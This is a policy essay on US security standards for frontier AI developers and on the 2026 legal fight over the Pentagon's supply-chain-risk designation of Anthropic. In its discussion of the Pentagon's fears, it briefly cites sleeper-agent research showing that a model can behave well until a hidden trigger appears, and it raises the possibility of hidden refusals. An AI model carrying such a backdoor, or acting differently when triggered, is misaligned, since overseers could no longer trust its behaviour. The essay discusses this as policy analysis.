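The complaint is stronger against broad duties to audit and report than against a duty to protect the weights of the most capable models, because no small company can train such a model cheaply. A firm that adapts somebody else's model for an insurance office has nothing that a spy agency couldn't get more easily elsewhere. It doesn't need an SL4 facility, and a well-written law would exempt it.

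Revenue is a poor test for deciding which AI developers must meet security standards. A start-up that has raised billions from investors and built an extremely capable model, but has not released it or sold anything yet, would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold in the June draft. The capability of a developer's models is a better test, though someone has to measure it.

Open-weight developers need an explicit exemption from any duty to keep weights secret, because they intend to publish theirs. A law that treated publication as a leak would ban open models. Some safety campaigners do want to restrict the most dangerous downloadable models, but Congress should debate such restrictions openly rather than impose them by accident in a security bill.

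Researchers outside the companies also worry that strict security reduces the number of people who can study a model. The dangers outsiders find are often ones the company missed or preferred not to discuss. Amodei's own plan involves this conflict, because he wants outside evaluators working inside developers, and each evaluator would be one more person who might leak or steal. The sensible solution is to give a small number of vetted outsiders the same restricted tools as the company's researchers, along with a legal right of access so that a developer cannot use security as a reason to keep them out.

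The same excuse could be used against whistleblowers. An employee who reports that model weights are on an unprotected server has to describe the server, which a strict confidentiality rule would forbid. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute proposed a federal whistleblower programme covering negligent practices that strengthen America's adversaries, and a list of security incidents that companies must always report. Both would help inspectors, who would otherwise visit the company only a few days a year, mostly by appointment. A federal security law that doesn't protect whistleblowers could easily leave the public less informed than it is now.

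### Three ways to design a standard

The simplest design is a fixed standard that requires every developer above some threshold to meet, say, SL3. Companies would know what to build, and inspectors would know what to look for. But one level cannot suit every model. SL3 is a heavy burden for a model that is about to become obsolete, and it is too weak for a model that could find flaws in every bank's software, because SL3 is not meant to stop attacks by leading states.

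A rising standard would require stronger security as models become more capable. IST, a security think tank, took roughly this view in 2025, saying that the models of the time might not yet need strict security but later ones could carry risks "akin to nuclear proliferation". Google and Anthropic already tie their own security plans to what their models can do, so the engineers who would have to apply such a standard are familiar with the idea.

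The weak point of tying required security to a model's capabilities is timing. A developer learns what a model can do by testing it, but by then the weights exist and may already have been stolen. Secure buildings also take years to build. The required level would therefore have to depend on a forecast made before training starts, and the developer would have to stop if the model turned out to be more capable than its security allowed. Companies would be tempted to forecast low or test half-heartedly, so someone independent has to do the measuring. The required level should also be able to fall once anyone can download an equally capable model.

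The third design is a secure facility that the government pays for and developers use. The United States has done something similar with its nuclear weapons laboratories, which the government owns and contractors run. NSPM-11 asked officials to plan high-security computing centres, but for the government's own AI work. The NSA playbook bill would have the agency outline highly secure, government-run AI systems in case they become necessary.

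A government site could have cleared guards, certified encryption and help from intelligence agencies, none of which a company can simply buy. But it would be a poor place to run a commercial service, many foreign researchers might be unable to work there, and officials would have physical control of the country's most powerful models. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that rules made under this much uncertainty should have few downsides if the danger proves smaller than expected, avoid penalising cautious companies, and be hard to misuse. A national AI laboratory does badly on the first and third tests, but a small pilot site that several developers could try does much better.

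I think a rising standard with a fixed minimum is the best of these designs. All developers of leading closed models would have to be able to stop ordinary criminals and dishonest employees. Developers of more dangerous models would need stronger security, and would have to start building it before it was needed.

### Who would pay and who would inspect

Under a mandate, the developer pays first, then passes on what it can to customers and investors. A subsidy could achieve the same security without compulsion. In the earlier example, the measure cost $300 million and was worth $100 million to the company, so a little over $200 million of public money would persuade the company to adopt it. Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for security at some of the richest companies in the world.

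Public money makes more sense for things that every developer needs but none will fund alone, such as research on tamper-proof chips. Guards, isolated networks and lost research time are ordinary costs of making a dangerous product, and the developer should bear them.

Using private auditors as inspectors costs the government the least. Under the June draft, each large developer would have hired an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. An auditor who depends on the client for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. CAISI could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors to companies and collecting the fees itself.

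The NSA would be a much more demanding inspector. It knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks because it does the same to them. Its hacking is also the objection to giving it the job alone, because an agency that collects software flaws for its own operations may not always want to tell a company about one. The NSA also works in secret, so a developer that failed an inspection might have no way to challenge the result.

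The two jobs can be separated. NSA specialists could carry out the test attacks, and CAISI could decide whether the developer had met the standard, publish the result without the technical details, and hear appeals. CAISI would need far more staff to do this properly. The inspectors would also need stricter vetting than almost anyone they inspected, because a team that had tested every leading developer would know how to steal from all of them.

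## The risk that security powers are misused

A security standard with published criteria and a right of appeal would limit the inspectors as well as the developers they inspect. The powers the government used against Anthropic in 2026 had much weaker limits.

A discretionary security power lets an official decide that one named firm is a danger. Governments need some powers of this kind, because nobody can write a rule in advance for every hostile supplier. But an official can also use one to win a dispute with a firm, and the firm may have no comparable case to cite in its defense. A published rule is harder to misuse this way, because it applies to every firm in the same position and firms can read it before deciding what to do. Any contractor can look up the 110 practices that CMMC checks, and can complain if a rival wins work without following them.

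### How a supply-chain-risk designation works

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of title 10, because it feared that a global technology industry would let enemies plant flaws in military systems. Other agencies can also use the newer one, section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table draws on two rulings about Anthropic: the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

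| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The conduct feared | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What the official must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
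| Notice to the firm | The statute does not require it in advance, though the Constitution may | In advance, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| What the firm loses | Work on national security systems | The agency's contracts, and subcontracts on its projects |
| Where the firm can challenge it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days |

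Under section 3252, the defence secretary must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations further require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

A court can review whether the firm fits the legal definition, whether officials followed the required steps, and whether the record supports their conclusion. It can also hear constitutional claims. Judges largely defer to officials' predictions about national security, so in practice the definition and the procedure matter most.

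### How a contract dispute became a security case

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks a target by itself.

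In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no vendor should hold a veto over the armed forces. Both positions are reasonable, and a customer and supplier who disagree this much can stop doing business. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

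On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to the military and essential to it.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment and was also negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft.

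The order applied even to agencies uninvolved in the dispute, including the one that oversees housing finance. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors' unrelated business with the company. They also told the court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, though few customers could have inferred this from Hegseth's announcement.

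### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in California and the section 4713 designation in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the section 4713 designation on 8 April. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

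On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence, and six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss less intrusive measures. Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

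The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the decision depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate" in section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas held that manipulating a product does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The majority also accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards.

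Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress had meant hostile or deceptive acts. In her view, the majority's reading lets the defence secretary threaten any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction he dislikes. The lawyers in National Law Review go further and argue that a software company might now count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying its bill. No official has tried to apply the law this way, but little in the majority's definition rules it out, because the definition ignores motive.

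The two courts agree on more than their results suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and accepted that the older law requires hostile intent. They disagree mainly about retaliation. The majority pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and excluded the company only after it refused a contract term. Lin cited a memo in which Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

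The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why a housing regulator also had to stop or why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from private customers. Those measures make much more sense as punishment, so Lin has the stronger argument on the wider bans, which the appeals court was not considering.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively applies to every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,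 thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. No decision on rehearing had been reported by early December. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling too.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Other agencies can use Claude, and some wanted to do so even while the government was calling its maker, Anthropic, a threat. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using the company's Mythos model.

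### Was there a security problem?

The Pentagon's main reasons did not involve a foreign government. Michael's four-page memo cited Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press, and an occasion when one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. In a court declaration two weeks after the designation, Michael also cited Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens. Other leading developers employ them too. Lin wrote that by the summer, "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic on which the government still relied.

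The memo did warn of possible back doors, and it said that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

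The fear that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", which MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes from Katsas, still deserves some weight. Claude had refused requests from government users before, but in the incident that government lawyers kept citing, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but the sleeper-agent experiment by Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model can behave well until a particular condition appears.

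However, any company's model could contain a hidden refusal. That is a reason to test all of them hard and keep a second supplier ready, not to single out the company that announced its limits in advance. On the public evidence, the Pentagon used a security power in a dispute over contract terms.

This harms security as well as Anthropic. The appeals court relied partly on the company's own descriptions of how it trains Claude to follow principles. That gives developers a reason to publish less about their safeguards and to hesitate before disclosing their weaknesses to an agency.

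### Ending contracts under NSPM-11

President Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, while both cases were pending. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, although officials can grant waivers of up to one year. So agencies could now cancel a company's contracts over a dispute like Anthropic's without anyone calling the company a saboteur.

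The government argues that its forces must not depend on a supplier who can switch a system off. This is a serious concern. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Whether or not his decision was right, commanders would want to know about such a limit before the day of an operation.

Ending a contract is also a milder step than a designation, because it does not by itself stop other contractors from using the product. The word "repeatedly" gives a firm some protection against losing its business over a single argument. But the agency judges the firm's conduct, so an agency that wants better terms can describe the firm's objections as acts against policy. A firm whose waiver is about to expire will be inclined to accept those terms.

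Contract terms could deal more directly with the risk that a supplier cuts off access to its model. The Pentagon could require that the model run on government machines, that the supplier give a year's notice before withdrawing it, and that critical systems also work with a rival's model. Officials could check whether these terms were met without judging the company's attitude.

### Is the review of new models a licence in disguise?

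The June executive order on early access to new models said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out. But ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models.

The liberal think tank argues that the order, the controls and the unpublished review framework together amount to licensing without a law. Third Way, a centrist think tank, makes a similar criticism. The best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, which the company said was at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news", since OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company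 permission to proceed.

OpenAI lost less than two weeks, and it might have agreed to the government's request anyway. But it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. A company that could face the same treatment for refusing is under much the same pressure to comply with a request as with an order.

An informal licence can be worse for a company than a formal one. A licensing law would normally set the standard an applicant must meet, a time limit for the decision and a route of appeal. OpenAI's customers had no published standard for judging the delay, and smaller developers could not tell whether they would face a delay too.

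The Center for American Progress also describes a hypothetical abuse by a president, in which officials let one political party's committee use a new model before an election but keep it from the other party's. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, but it applies the warning to "any president" and accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, limited and temporary power to restrict a model.

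### When secrecy and speed are justified

Supporters of discretion can reply that a public process would sometimes defeat its own purpose. If officials explained exactly how a model helps someone break into a power station, they would be teaching attackers how to do it. A month-long hearing is also little use when a dangerous model is already available to the public.

Both arguments are sound, but they don't justify everything the government has done. Officials can keep a weakness secret and still publish the deadline for a decision. In the Pentagon case, the government apparently had nothing to keep secret, since it filed its entire administrative record on the court's public docket.

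The government had a stronger case for acting quickly in June, when officials believed users could bypass the safeguards of a model already on sale, than in March. The Pentagon said it urgently had to exclude Claude, then gave itself 180 days to remove it. It could have given Anthropic a week to answer the memo and still finished on time. The National Law Review article reports that the appeals court accepted a "clean break" as a reasonable alternative to reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which might have been slow and expensive. That may justify removing Claude everywhere, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not respond first.

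An emergency is a reason to act before a hearing. It is not a reason to make the result permanent, as the Pentagon did.

### Which safeguards would prevent which abuse

| Safeguard | Abuse it would make harder |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | Inventing a standard for one firm, or holding a critic to a stricter one than its rivals |
| Notice, with reasons and time to answer | Excluding a firm on the strength of a factual mistake, such as a back door that does not exist |
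| Appeal to an independent body | Letting an official who is negotiating with a firm also decide whether it is a threat |
| Time limits | Keeping an emergency order in force as a bargaining tool after the emergency has passed |
| Reports to Congress | Putting quiet pressure on firms that are too dependent on the government to complain |

Several of these safeguards already existed in March but did not stop Hegseth. His letters to Congress omitted the discussion that the law requires, and Congress did not ask for more information. A designation should lapse automatically if the report to Congress is missing or incomplete, so that an official gains nothing by leaving parts out.

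Notice alone is also weak protection. According to Anthropic's petition, the appeals judges treated the missing steps as harmless because a response from the company would not have changed Secretary Hegseth's decision. They may well be right, since he had publicly called it final. But a duty to listen protects nobody if an official can escape it by deciding in advance. A firm needs someone other than that official to hear its answer, so independent appeal is the most valuable item in the table. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy is not a good reason to refuse an appeal.

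Published criteria would help most with informal licensing, where a company may never receive a formal decision to appeal. They would also let officials show that they had treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike. The criteria would have to describe conduct or capabilities, because a test such as "trustworthiness" would leave officials with as much discretion as they have now.

A time limit is the easiest safeguard to add, because the government could still act immediately and justify the restriction afterwards. Congress could allow emergency restrictions for 30 days and require a court's approval for anything longer. The June export controls lasted 18 days, so they would have fallen within that limit. The Pentagon would have had to justify its designation of Anthropic to a judge by early April.
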